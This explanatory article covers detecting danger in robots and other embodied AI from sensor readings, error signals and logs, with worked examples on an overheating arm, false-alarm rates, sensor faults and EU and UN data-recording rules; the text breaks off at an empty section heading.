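# Detecting risk in robots and other embodied AI from sensor anomalies and readings near dangerous limits

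## What a robot's sensors can reveal about danger

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts on the physical world through a body, such as a factory arm, a warehouse robot, a humanoid, a self-driving car or a drone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the engineering literature, limits the term to systems that perceive, decide and act through hardware, and then perceive what their action changed. When these systems fail, they can directly cause physical harm, for example by bringing down a shelf. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, treat this as what distinguishes embodied AI from purely digital AI such as chatbots.

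Robots carry many sensors, mostly because their controllers rely on them for movement. The same readings can show danger before anyone gets hurt, such as when a motor grows hotter or an arm draws more current than usual for the same movement. Sensor-based risk detection means watching for such signs, judging how serious the event could be and responding in time. Engineers have long used fixed limits and statistical methods to detect these signs. A newer idea is to give the sensor record to a language model, which rates the severity.

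### What the sensors measure

According to Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide*, the controller for the company's industrial robot arms can report the position, speed, motor current and temperature of every joint. It can also report the speed and acceleration of the tool at the end of the arm and the force acting on it. It can send these readings up to 500 times a second. Kinova (2026), another maker of robot arms, also lists torque and voltage sensors, an accelerometer and a gyroscope for its Gen3 arm. Robots measure distance with cameras, laser scanners or depth sensors. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) describes a time-of-flight sensor in the gripper of the arm sold for its four-legged robot Spot. The sensor measures distance by timing reflected light.

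Robot components also send error signals when they detect a fault or an exceeded limit. Boston Dynamics' developer page *Faults* gives examples ranging from a problem with one camera to an overheating battery.

The most useful readings are often comparisons. Universal Robots' controllers report each joint's target and actual positions, along with a ratio for the deviation between them. When that ratio reaches 1.0, a safety function automatically halts the robot. This is called a protective stop, as distinct from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. A rise in the ratio from 0.3 to 0.8 over a week would not trigger a protective stop, but a technician might well want to know about it.

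Some of the numbers are estimates. Engineered Arts' *Can prevent a robot joint from moving* describes robots whose software calculates motor temperature from a mathematical model, with settings such as the temperature of the surroundings. A wrong setting makes the estimate wrong even though no sensor has failed. (Real sensors have troubles of their own: they drift, freeze and lag.)

Joint readings also reveal little about a robot's surroundings, such as who is standing next to it or what is in a box, though they are good evidence about the state of the machine. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that safety requires not only avoiding collisions and excessive force but also keeping the steps of a task in a safe order, ending autonomous work when it is no longer justifiable, and interpreting the task correctly. A robot that fetches drain cleaner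 instead of dish soap may have normal joint readings throughout.

### From measurement to response

Detection is one step in a longer process. Software stores each sensor reading with its time. A detector compares the readings with a limit or with past operation and may raise an alert. If it does, the software saves an event record, which contains the sensor data and context from just before to just after the alert. A person or a language model then rates the severity, meaning how bad the harm would be if nothing stopped the event. Finally, the machine or its operator responds, perhaps by slowing the machine or bringing it to a safe state, which it can enter and hold without endangering anyone.

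Boston Dynamics tells its customers to estimate a risk by combining the severity of the harm with its likelihood, since a rare but terrible event calls for different precautions than a frequent but trivial one.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late for safe intervention. The survey therefore recommends that, for each condition they monitor, engineers write down the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the rule for deciding that the assumption has failed, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event.

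### The example of the overheating arm

The following sections use one illustrative example, in which a wheeled robot with a single arm holds a 6 kg box beside a worker. The arm is not moving, but its shoulder motor must produce torque to hold the box up. This takes current, which heats the motor. If the motor reaches 100 °C, the drive (the electronics that supply its power) shuts it off to prevent damage. The shoulder then goes limp, and the arm may drop with the box.

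Real machines share the features that make the fictional robot dangerous. Boston Dynamics rates the Spot arm to lift up to 11 kg, but only 5 kg continuously at half a metre's extension, so a robot can lift a load that it cannot keep holding. Yamaha describes a controller that switches off motor control when its driver overheats. Kinova says its arm shuts down above a temperature threshold, after notifying the user, to protect the hardware. The arm has no mechanical brakes, and Kinova warns that it will fall if the power fails or an unrecoverable error occurs, although mechanisms in the joints slow the descent.

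Something close to the example seems to have happened to a customer of the robot maker UFACTORY. In *How to handle S15 error*, a 2023 post on the company's support forum, Hyun-Gi reported that an arm had lost its strength and fallen. Nobody had used it for about a month, but it had stood with one joint at a high angle. A support representative replied that this posture puts a large torque on the joint and causes overheating. This is a single case, diagnosed from the user's description and a screenshot of the error log, so it shows that the sequence is plausible but not how common it is.

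Other designs respond to heat more gently. *Fail-safe due to temperature rise*, from the robot maker ugo, explains that when an arm motor gets too hot, a recorded voice asks people to move away. The arm then goes to a protective position until it has cooled below 45 degrees.

A monitor for the example robot could follow the five-part form. The assumption is that the shoulder can keep holding the box. The signal is motor temperature, updated once a second, and the rule is to alert at, for example, 85 °C. The robot must respond by setting the box down before the motor reaches 100 °C, and the operator decides when work resumes. The margin is the distance between the present reading and the limit, so at 85 °C it is 15 °C. The time to limit is the margin divided by the speed at which the reading approaches the limit. If the temperature rises by 3 °C a minute, the time to limit is five minutes.

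### Fault, anomaly, limit violation and hazard

People often use these words as if they meant the same thing. Each can occur without the other three.

| Term | Meaning | A case where it occurs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A defect in a component, such as a stuck sensor or a worn brake | An idle robot stands in an empty hall. Its temperature sensor has frozen at 21 °C, which happens to be the right value. |
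| Anomaly | A reading or pattern that differs from nominal data, the records of operation known to have been normal | The warehouse switches to lighter boxes, and the motors draw less current than in any earlier record. |
| Limit violation | A reading beyond a limit, the fixed value past which engineers treat operation as unsafe | The tool slightly exceeds its speed limit whenever the arm straightens. It did so throughout the nominal data too, and nobody is within reach. |
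| Hazard | A situation that could cause harm | A worker leans into the path of an arm that is working exactly as it should. |

The speeding tool and the leaning worker are both realistic. Boston Dynamics notes that the Spot arm can briefly move faster than the selected speed, for instance when a joint nears the end of its range. The company also cautions that Spot's obstacle avoidance covers only the body and legs, so it will not keep the arm from hitting things. The motor data from such an arm may not change until it hits something.

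The overheating arm shows why the distinction matters. At 95 °C it has no fault, because a loaded motor is supposed to get warm, and it has violated no limit. The heat may not count as an anomaly either, because the temperature curve looks ordinary if the robot has often held boxes for this long in the nominal data. Yet the hazard has existed since the robot lifted the box beside the worker, and a detector that looks only for anomalies might raise no alert before the arm drops.

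### Why nearly all alerts can be false

A false alarm is an alert when nothing dangerous is happening. A missed detection is a dangerous event that raises no alert. Precision is the share of alerts raised by real danger. Precision depends heavily on how rare the danger is.

Suppose that the monitor on the example robot decides once a second whether to raise an alert. An 8-hour shift has 8 × 3,600 = 28,800 seconds, and so 28,800 decisions. Suppose also that the monitor raises a false alarm in only 0.1% of them. Real danger occurs once in 1,000 shifts, and the monitor catches it 95% of the time. The sums are then:

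- False alarms per shift: 28,800 × 0.001 = 28.8, or about 29
- False alarms in 1,000 shifts: 28,800
- Real alerts in 1,000 shifts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- Precision: 0.95 / (0.95 + 28,800), or about 1 in 30,000

If each alert takes a minute to check, a worker spends almost half an hour of every shift checking alerts, and the first real danger comes up after an average of 1,000 shifts (about 2.7 years at one shift a day). Most people would stop checking long before then. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload as one of the ways monitors fail, along with incomplete coverage, stale information and wrong thresholds.

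Detecting more of the dangerous events would barely improve precision, the share of alerts that are real. Even perfect detection would raise it only to about 1 in 29,000. The false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of all alerts to be real, the monitor could raise only about one false alarm in 30 million decisions.

A second check on each alert helps, which is part of the appeal of using a language model. If the check discards 99 of every 100 false alarms, keeps 95 of every 100 real alerts, and makes mistakes independently of the detector, about one in 320 of the remaining alerts is real. That is still a small share, but the worker now gets a false alarm only once every three or four shifts, which is bearable. However, the two steps together miss about one dangerous event in ten, while the detector alone missed one in twenty.

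The calculation simplifies what happens in a real warehouse. False alarms tend to cluster, so 29 seconds of them may be a single half-minute episode that someone deals with once. How disruptive they are also depends on how the robot responds. Slowing down for a moment 29 times a day wastes a little time, but halting abruptly with a heavy box in the gripper creates a new problem each time.

### Why a monitor does not replace certified safety functions

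A certified safety function is a protective function, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit, that an assessor has checked against a published standard, including how fast it reacts and what happens when one of its own parts fails. A monitor of the kind described here has no such certification and reacts more slowly. Boston Dynamics gives 200 milliseconds as the maximum response time of the stopping function for Spot with its arm, whereas the monitor in the example decides once a second. A box dropped from one metre reaches the floor in under half a second, so if the shoulder loses power, the box may land before the monitor's next decision.

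The Spot arm has a software force limiter that reduces forces which could unbalance the robot, but Boston Dynamics warns, "This is not a safety function." Even if the limiter works well every day, a customer should not rely on it when deciding how close people may stand. The data a monitor uses call for similar caution. Universal Robots states that a controller short of computing power will skip some data packages and send only the most recent. This hardly matters for drawing graphs, but a monitor may miss the readings it needed to detect a danger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that force and collision protection run locally on the robot, keep working when central monitoring fails, and remain outside the direct control of the AI model that plans the task.

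Most safety functions respond by stopping the machine, which can itself do harm. When Spot makes a safety-related stop, its motors lose power and its arm collapses. Boston Dynamics designed it this way because a stiff arm could flail or prevent the robot from settling, and it tells operators to allow at least 1.2 metres in front and behind and 2 metres to the sides. On stairs, the whole robot may tip over. A self-driving car can also do harm during a manoeuvre meant to make things safe. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. For the arm with the box, a stop that cuts motor power at 95 °C could make it drop the box.

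A monitor is useful in the minutes before that point. With enough warning, the robot can put the box down while the shoulder still has power, so neither the drive's cut-off nor a protective stop is needed. But the monitor in the example misses one dangerous event in twenty, so the worker also needs protection that does not depend on an alert, such as a brake on the shoulder joint or an enforced distance from the arm.

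## Recording sensor data accurately enough to judge risk

The example robot's shoulder motor is heating at 3 °C a minute, so if the sensor is accurate, there are five minutes between the alert at 85 °C and the cut-off at 100 °C. If the sensor reads 8 °C too low, the motor is already at 93 °C when the alert comes, and 2 minutes and 20 seconds remain. If it reads 8 °C too high, the alert comes at 77 °C and a worker goes to check the robot earlier than necessary.

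### How a reading can hide or invent a danger

A sensor's accuracy is how close its readings are to the true value, and its precision is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A sensor that is always 8 °C off is inaccurate but may still be very precise. Because "precision" also means the share of alerts that are real, "repeatability" is clearer here.

Poor repeatability matters most when software calculates how fast a reading is changing. The shoulder motor warms by 0.05 °C a second. If each reading can be off by 2 °C in either direction, two readings a second apart can differ by about 4 °C, and software that doesn't allow for this error will calculate that the motor is four seconds from its limit. Averaging over a minute removes most of the scatter, but the average then reflects the motor's temperature half a minute earlier.

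Resolution is the smallest change that a record can show. If software stores temperatures in whole degrees, the motor's temperature appears to stay the same for 20 seconds and then jump by a degree. Storing more decimal places would smooth the curve but wouldn't make the sensor more accurate, so a reading of 85.013 °C can still be off by 8 °C.

The sampling rate is the number of readings per second. Suppose a gripper knocks against a worker's hand and the force peaks for 20 milliseconds (ms). At 10 readings a second (10 Hz), the readings are 100 ms apart, so only about one in five such peaks would contain a reading, and the rest would go unrecorded. At 50 Hz, the readings are 20 ms apart, so every peak would contain at least one, though it may fall on the edge of the peak and show only a fraction of the force. At 500 Hz, the rate that Universal Robots' controllers offer, each peak would contain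 about ten readings.

Crash recorders in cars have the same problem. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation, summarises a September 2026 paper by BASt, Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. BASt found that recording a car's yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis) at 10 Hz or more reduces timing uncertainty from 500 ms to 100 ms. That helps an investigator reconstruct a skid, but an uncertainty of 100 ms would be far too coarse for the knock on the hand.

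Slow sampling can also make the record show movement that didn't happen. If an arm vibrates nine times a second and the software reads its position ten times a second, each reading falls slightly earlier in the vibration's cycle than the last. The record then shows the arm swaying once a second. Engineers prevent this error, called aliasing, by filtering out fast vibrations before sampling, but the filter also flattens short force peaks.

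Delay is the time between a physical change and the reading that reflects it. A temperature sensor on the outside of a motor warms up later than the copper winding inside. If the reading lags by one minute while the motor heats at 3 °C a minute, the winding is at 88 °C when the recorded temperature is 85 °C. The winding will then reach a 100 °C limit in four minutes, not the five that the reading implies. Faster heating makes this error larger and also leaves less time to respond.

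Clocks that disagree cause a related error when a robot combines data from several devices. If the camera's clock is 50 ms off from the clock in the robot's wheels and the robot drives at 1.5 m/s, the software matches each image with the wrong robot position. It then misplaces the objects in the image by 0.05 s × 1.5 m/s = 7.5 cm, so a hand that seems to be 5 cm clear of the robot's arm may be in its path.

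A clock offset can reverse the recorded order of events. Suppose the arm hits the worker and the controller orders a stop 30 ms later. If the force sensor's clock runs 50 ms ahead of the controller's, the record shows the stop command before the impact, as if the arm had kept moving after the command. An investigator might then look for a fault in the brakes, when the robot had actually failed to detect the worker in time.

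### Sensor faults and the checks that catch them

A healthy sensor can mislead in all of these ways. Faulty sensors add errors of their own, most of which fall into five types.

| Fault | Example in the shoulder motor's temperature record | A check that can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, a constant error | Every reading is 8 °C too low. | After a night without power, all the motors should be at room temperature, so the wrong sensor stands out. |
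| Drift, an error that grows slowly | The readings fall another 1 °C behind every month. | A technician repeats the morning comparison and keeps the results, so that the trend becomes visible. |
| Stuck value | The reading stays at 62.4 °C for an hour while the motor current doubles. | Software looks for readings that stay exactly the same when related readings change. |
| Spike, a brief false reading | One reading of 140 °C appears between two of 62 °C. | Software rejects changes that are physically impossible, since a heavy motor cannot heat by 78 °C in a second. |
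| Dropout, a gap in the data | No readings arrive for 12 seconds. | Each message carries a counter, and software marks the last value as out of date after a set time. |

A filter that deletes sudden jumps would be a mistake on a force sensor, because real forces can jump within milliseconds. It would delete the readings from a knock on a worker's hand. Engineers therefore need a separate rule for each quantity, based on how fast that quantity can physically change.

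Dropouts are most dangerous when software conceals them. Some programs fill a gap by repeating the last value, which makes the temperature of an overheating motor look steady. Others fill it with zeros, which makes the motor look cold. Gaps also tend to come at bad moments, because a controller that skips data when it is short of computing power may well be busiest when something unusual is happening.

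Sensor readings can also be checked against physics. Holding a 6 kg box half a metre from the shoulder takes a torque of 6 × 9.81 × 0.5, or about 29 newton-metres, plus whatever the arm's own weight requires. If the torque sensor shows only 12 newton-metres, either the sensor is wrong or the gripper no longer holds the box. The heat a motor winding produces rises with the square of the current, so 50% more current produces 2.25 times as much heat. If the measured temperature does not respond over several minutes, the temperature sensor has probably failed.

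### Why sensors fail together

A second sensor on the same motor can reveal a small bias that physics-based checks would miss. When the two sensors disagree, one is wrong, but the software can't determine which, so the cautious choice is to act on the more alarming reading. With three sensors, the software can use the middle reading and ignore a single bad one.

Redundancy works well only when the sensors fail for separate reasons. Suppose each of two temperature sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing during a shift. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same shift about once in a million shifts. Suppose instead that 5% of failures come from something that disables both, such as a damaged shared cable. The chance of losing both is then roughly 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. A third sensor on the same cable would hardly help. Engineers call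 the 5% the beta factor and often have to estimate it from experience because joint failures are rare.

Sensors can fail together because they share a power supply or a software bug, or because a low sun blinds every camera on one side of the robot. Shared calibration errors are especially hard to notice. If a technician adjusts two temperature sensors with the same faulty thermometer, their readings will agree but be wrong.

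Sensors that work on different principles share fewer causes of error. A software estimate of motor temperature, like the one Engineered Arts uses, depends on the measured current and on settings such as room temperature, but not on the cable to the temperature sensor. The estimate and the sensor can both be wrong, but they are less likely to be wrong at the same time and by the same amount.

People can also disturb sensors on purpose. An attacker may create a false signal for the sensor to measure, for instance by imitating a satellite positioning signal, or may alter readings on their way to the controller. Sensors of the same type will probably respond to the same false signal. Cryptographic authentication can reveal altered readings, but not a signal that was false before the sensor measured it. Comparing readings with those from a different kind of sensor offers some protection, although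 a careful attacker will try to keep the false values plausible.

### What to save when an alert comes

Joint data takes up little space. An arm with seven joints that reports six quantities for each has 42 channels. If each reading takes 4 bytes and the controller records 1,000 readings a second per channel, the sums are:

- Data per second: 42 × 4 × 1,000 = 168,000 bytes
- Data per hour: 168,000 × 3,600 = 604,800,000 bytes, or about 0.6 GB

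Apart from camera footage, an 8-hour shift produces about 5 GB of sensor data, which fits on a cheap disk. A single high-definition camera recording 30 uncompressed colour images a second produces about 670 GB an hour, over 1,000 times the hourly amount from the other sensors. Compression greatly reduces this but can blur details needed to judge risk.

The usual solution is a rolling buffer, a memory that holds the most recent data and overwrites the oldest. When an alert comes, software copies the buffer to permanent storage and keeps recording for a while. How long the buffer should be depends on the danger. A few seconds can show a collision, but the shoulder motor takes 20 minutes to heat from 25 °C to 85 °C, so a ten-second buffer would show almost no change in temperature. A robot can keep two buffers, one with all 42 channels at 1,000 Hz for the last 30 seconds (about 5 MB) and another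 with one reading per channel per second for the last hour (about 0.6 MB).

Someone also has to decide what triggers a recording. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA, associations of vehicle manufacturers and their suppliers, argue that sudden deceleration, an intervention by a safety system and the vehicle's last stop are unreliable signs of a crash in lorries and buses. They add that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for keeping records over several months, and they prefer a trigger tied to a detected collision. Their members would have to build the recorders, so the associations have an interest in narrow recording requirements, but a trigger that reacts to every hard stop can fill the memory with trivial events.

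A narrow trigger, by contrast, can miss a danger. Nothing then saves the buffer, and the evidence is lost within minutes, so a robot should also have a button that lets workers save the buffer themselves. Evidence from another field suggests that they would use it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

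To work out afterwards what happened to the arm, an investigator needs an event record with at least the following:

- The raw readings with their times, before any averaging. A one-minute average cannot show a 20 ms knock.
- The commands that the controller sent. A jump in current is normal if the controller ordered a fast lift, but not if it ordered the arm to hold still.
- The software versions and settings, since an update can change how the robot moves or how it calculates a reading.
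- The health of each sensor, including its error signals, its last calibration, any gaps in its data and the estimated error of its clock.
- The limits in force at the time. If someone raised the alert temperature from 80 °C to 85 °C the week before, that may explain why the warning came late.
- The task, the load and whether people were nearby.

Robots that follow instructions in ordinary language also need a log of the inputs to their planning software. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) conclude that investigating incidents involving software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, requires activity logs, system documentation and information about the agents' tools. They describe a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks its access to the order history. A robot could fail in the same way if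 its planning software sent it down an aisle after the camera feed had dropped out. The joint readings would look normal, so investigators would need the log of the planner's inputs to find the cause.

Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators also need organisational records, such as design changes after deployment, documented safeguards and how staff approve or escalate decisions. These records are usually kept in emails and maintenance files rather than in the robot. A person or language model rating severity from sensor data alone will not know, for example, that a site manager had postponed a brake inspection.

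### What the law requires machines to record

The EU's Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) covers many machines, including industrial robots. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Countries may not block the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the old directive before that date, so many robots without the new records will remain in use.

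The regulation requires control systems to be able to log interventions and any safety software uploaded after the machine goes on sale, and to keep the log for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which roughly means that they learn, and with varying levels of autonomy must also be able to record data on the decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year. Machines must also identify the software they need to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration.

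For the overheating arm, this would preserve the software version and evidence of changes to the configuration, but not necessarily the temperature curve. Neither recording duty mentions raw sensor readings, sampling rates or clocks. The one-year duty would cover the temperature monitor only if the monitor were part of a safety system in a self-evolving machine. Both logs serve only to show a national authority, on reasoned request, that the machine conforms to the regulation. These provisions give injured workers and researchers no right to see the logs.

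*Article 12* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and must support monitoring after sale and during use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It leaves the choice of sensor readings to the manufacturer.

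A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to systems in areas that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the legislators' reasons, attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

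The high-risk duties do not apply directly to industrial robots, because the Omnibus removed machinery from their direct scope to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission publishes them, it is unclear exactly what a robot's log will have to contain.

Whether a monitoring system counts as a safety component will also depend on how its manufacturer describes it. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation do not count. A company could therefore sell the same motor monitor as a safety device or as a maintenance aid, and it would clearly qualify only in the first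 case.

Rules for self-driving cars are more specific about data. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The vehicles must carry a system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless countries object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

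GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the group drafting the recording rules agreed that images should be mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. For rollovers, the group agreed on an interval for conventional crash recorders of 2.5 seconds before to 0.3 seconds after. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) also reports that in February the group had agreed on wording for power and communication failures but not on fire-resistant storage, which matters because a serious crash can destroy the only copy of the record.

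Regulators are also revising the rules for ordinary crash recorders. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* describes a proposal for higher sampling rates and for recording collisions with vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Hitting a pedestrian slows a car far less than hitting a wall, so a trigger based on deceleration alone may miss the collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) summarises another proposal, which leaves the vehicle's identity and location, its users, and the date and time of the event outside the recorder's scope. This protects privacy, but an investigator then needs another source to match the record with other evidence, such as traffic camera footage.

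In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. The recorder is "ethical" in that it would help people establish who or what was responsible for an accident. In 2022, Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues proposed a voluntary draft open standard for such recorders in social robots. A recorder of this kind would preserve the arm's temperature curve, which the Machinery Regulation may not require.

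### What companies share about near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as the arm putting the box down at 98 °C with a worker beside it. Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries and often have the same causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems that collect detailed data on near misses as well as accidents.

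Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses with AI. The AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but its definition covers only events that led to harm. The new UN vehicle rules may cover more events. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences". These reports are meant to inform regulators, not to make the sensor records public.

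Public information about incidents comes mostly from news reports and voluntary submissions. The public AI Incident Database accepts cases of near harm, but Ezell and colleagues note that such databases usually lack sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning before it acted. They probably also lack robots' joint readings and camera images, which can reveal trade secrets, identify workers or serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

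Better monitors are hard to build and test when few dangerous cases are recorded. If real danger comes up once in 1,000 shifts, a company with ten robots that each work one shift a day will record about one case every 100 days. A hundred such companies would together record about one a day. They could share readings from the robots' joints without the video, which would remove most of the risk to workers' privacy. But the records would be comparable only if the companies had used similar sampling rates, synchronised their clocks and noted which limits were in force.

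## Error signals that the machine reports itself

An engineer decides in advance which conditions trigger an error signal, so error signals don't require the records of past dangers that a monitor would need to learn from. Few such records exist. Error messages are also easier to interpret than an unusual pattern in the motor current, but a robot can report only the conditions that somebody programmed it to check.

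### Where error signals come from

The example arm, which holds a 6 kg box beside a worker, could produce error signals in five ways.

| Source | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test | Whether a component works, often at start-up | Before the shift, the controller sends a small current through each motor and checks that the current sensors register it. |
| Range check | Whether a reading is plausible and within its limits | The shoulder temperature reads −60 °C in a heated warehouse, which suggests a broken wire. |
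| Watchdog timer | Whether a program is still running | The control program freezes, and a separate circuit halts the arm. |
| Communication timeout | Whether messages keep arriving | The controller has heard nothing from the shoulder's drive for 10 ms. |
| Drive fault | Whether the electronics that power the motor are within their own limits | The drive measures 100 °C and shuts off the motor. |

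A watchdog timer counts down, for example from 50 ms, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the timer runs out, which reveals a failure that the program could not have reported itself. However, one part of a program may keep resetting the timer after another part, such as the one that calculates the arm's movements, has frozen. Engineers therefore allow a reset only when every important part has finished its work. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends keeping watchdogs, as well as force and collision protection, independent of the AI model.

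### From the component to the log

Suppose vibration breaks the wire to the shoulder's temperature sensor, and the reading drops to −60 °C. A monitor that alerts at 85 °C will not go off, however hot the motor gets, so the worker depends on the error signal.

The drive's range check rejects the reading. To avoid reacting to a single bad value, the drive waits for ten failed readings in a row, which takes a tenth of a second at 100 readings a second. It then stores a timestamped fault code until someone clears it. The controller's software looks up the code and sends a message with a severity level. Another program collects these messages from all the components, displays them and writes them to the log.

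A machine that logs an error only after ten failed readings in a row can miss a loose wire. If the wire loses contact for 50 ms whenever the arm shakes, it reconnects before ten readings fail, and the log shows nothing until the wire breaks completely.

Many robots use ROS (Robot Operating System), a collection of open-source software. ROS's *DiagnosticStatus* defines the message in which a component reports its health. The message contains the component's name, a hardware identifier, a description, a list of values and one of four levels: OK (0), WARN (1), ERROR (2) or STALE (3), which means the information is out of date. The definition does not specify how severe a problem must be to count as an ERROR. In *Additional levels in DiagnosticStatus*, a discussion on the ROS developers' forum, one participant uses WARN when a robot can keep working despite a problem and ERROR when it cannot.

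Manufacturers also have their own error codes. The da Vinci, made by Intuitive Surgical, is a surgical robot whose arms a surgeon steers from a console. *Expert consensus on robotic surgery for colorectal cancer (2015 edition)* describes how it signals two kinds of fault. For a recoverable fault, a light on the arm glows yellow, an alarm sounds and the staff follow instructions on the screen. For a non-recoverable fault, the light glows red, and the staff write down the error number for customer service and restart the system. If a severe fault keeps coming back, they remove the robot and finish the operation without it.

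Staff can see from the colour what to do next, and an engineer can use the number to find the cause. If the robot displayed only the number, staff would have to search a manual during an operation.

### Why silence must count as a signal

A component that has lost power cannot report it, so software that assumes everything is working when it receives no errors will miss the most complete failures. Components therefore have to report regularly that they are working, and the software has to detect when the reports stop.

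ROS's *Class GenericAnalyzer* describes a program that does this. If no update arrives from a component within a set time, 5 seconds by default, the program marks the component as stale and reports an error for the whole robot. Whether 5 seconds is short enough depends on the component. The example arm's shoulder motor warms by only 0.25 °C in that time, but a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 metres, so it would need a much shorter time limit for the scanner that detects people.

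A timeout detects a component that stops reporting but not one that never started, so the software also needs a list of the components it should hear from. In an example from ROS, the PR2, a research robot, has a list of the expected components of its power system.

In *How to disable timeout in diagnostics aggregator?*, a ROS user describes cutting out regular OK messages to save computing power, so that components sent only errors. The display then marked several components as stale. The user saw this as a nuisance, but without the OK messages, the software could not distinguish a healthy sensor from a dead one.

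ROS developers have changed how they treat "stale" components, which have stopped reporting. 130s (2012), in *diagnostic_msg/DiagnosticStatus should have "stale"?*, pointed out that the ROS message had only three levels, although the program that collected the messages was already publishing "stale" as a fourth. According to the ROS changelog, since March 2024 a group of components that have all gone stale no longer counts as an ERROR. An operator whose software looks only for ERROR could therefore miss the loss of a whole group of sensors after an update.

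In ROS, the level OK has the value 0, which programs also commonly give a variable before any data arrives. A message sent too early can therefore report OK when nothing has been checked. One participant in the forum discussion argues for this reason that 0 should mean "unknown".

With the da Vinci surgical robot, people could mistake the lack of a failure alert for a pass. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Class 2 Device Recall Da Vinci* (2026) describes a faulty test of the robot's arms. In 2022, Intuitive, the manufacturer, began addressing failures of the ball screws, which turn a motor's rotation into straight movement. It introduced a test for bent and misaligned screws, because these defects are an early sign that a screw may break. But the test did not alert technicians to whether an arm had passed or failed, so failing arms stayed in use on patients. In November 2025, the company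 told customers to stop using the affected systems. The recall covers 219 units.

An OK message is also limited evidence. It shows that the sender is running, but a stuck sensor can send the same wrong temperature every second with a new timestamp.

### How many dangerous failures go undetected

Engineers measure how well a machine detects its own failures by its diagnostic coverage:

Diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

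A dangerous failure is one that could lead to harm, such as when a temperature sensor reads too low, rather than one that only stops the robot needlessly.

Suppose that a robot has one dangerous failure per million hours of operation and that its diagnostic coverage is 90%. A company runs 10,000 such robots for 4,000 hours a year each:

- Hours of operation per year: 10,000 × 4,000 = 40 million
- Dangerous failures per year: 40 million / 1 million = 40
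- Detected: 40 × 0.90 = 36
- Undetected: 40 − 36 = 4

A single robot would have an undetected dangerous failure about once in 2,500 years, so its owner will probably never see one. The manufacturer should expect about four a year. At 99% coverage it should expect two every five years, and at 80%, eight a year. An engineer who overestimates coverage by ten percentage points can therefore underestimate the number of these failures by a factor of two.

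Coverage depends on how often each kind of failure happens, not on how many kinds the tests catch. If a drive can fail dangerously in ten ways and its self-tests detect nine, but the tenth accounts for half of all dangerous failures, coverage is 50% rather than 90%.

The figure also doesn't account for how long detection takes. A self-test at the start of an 8-hour shift will find a sensor that failed during the previous shift, but on average the robot will have worked with the bad sensor for four hours. The 36 detected failures are harmless only if the robot detects them early enough and then responds safely.

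Finally, the calculation assumes that failures are random and independent. But if all 10,000 robots run the same software version, they share its bugs, and the same situation can make any of them fail.

### What bugs in embodied AI software look like

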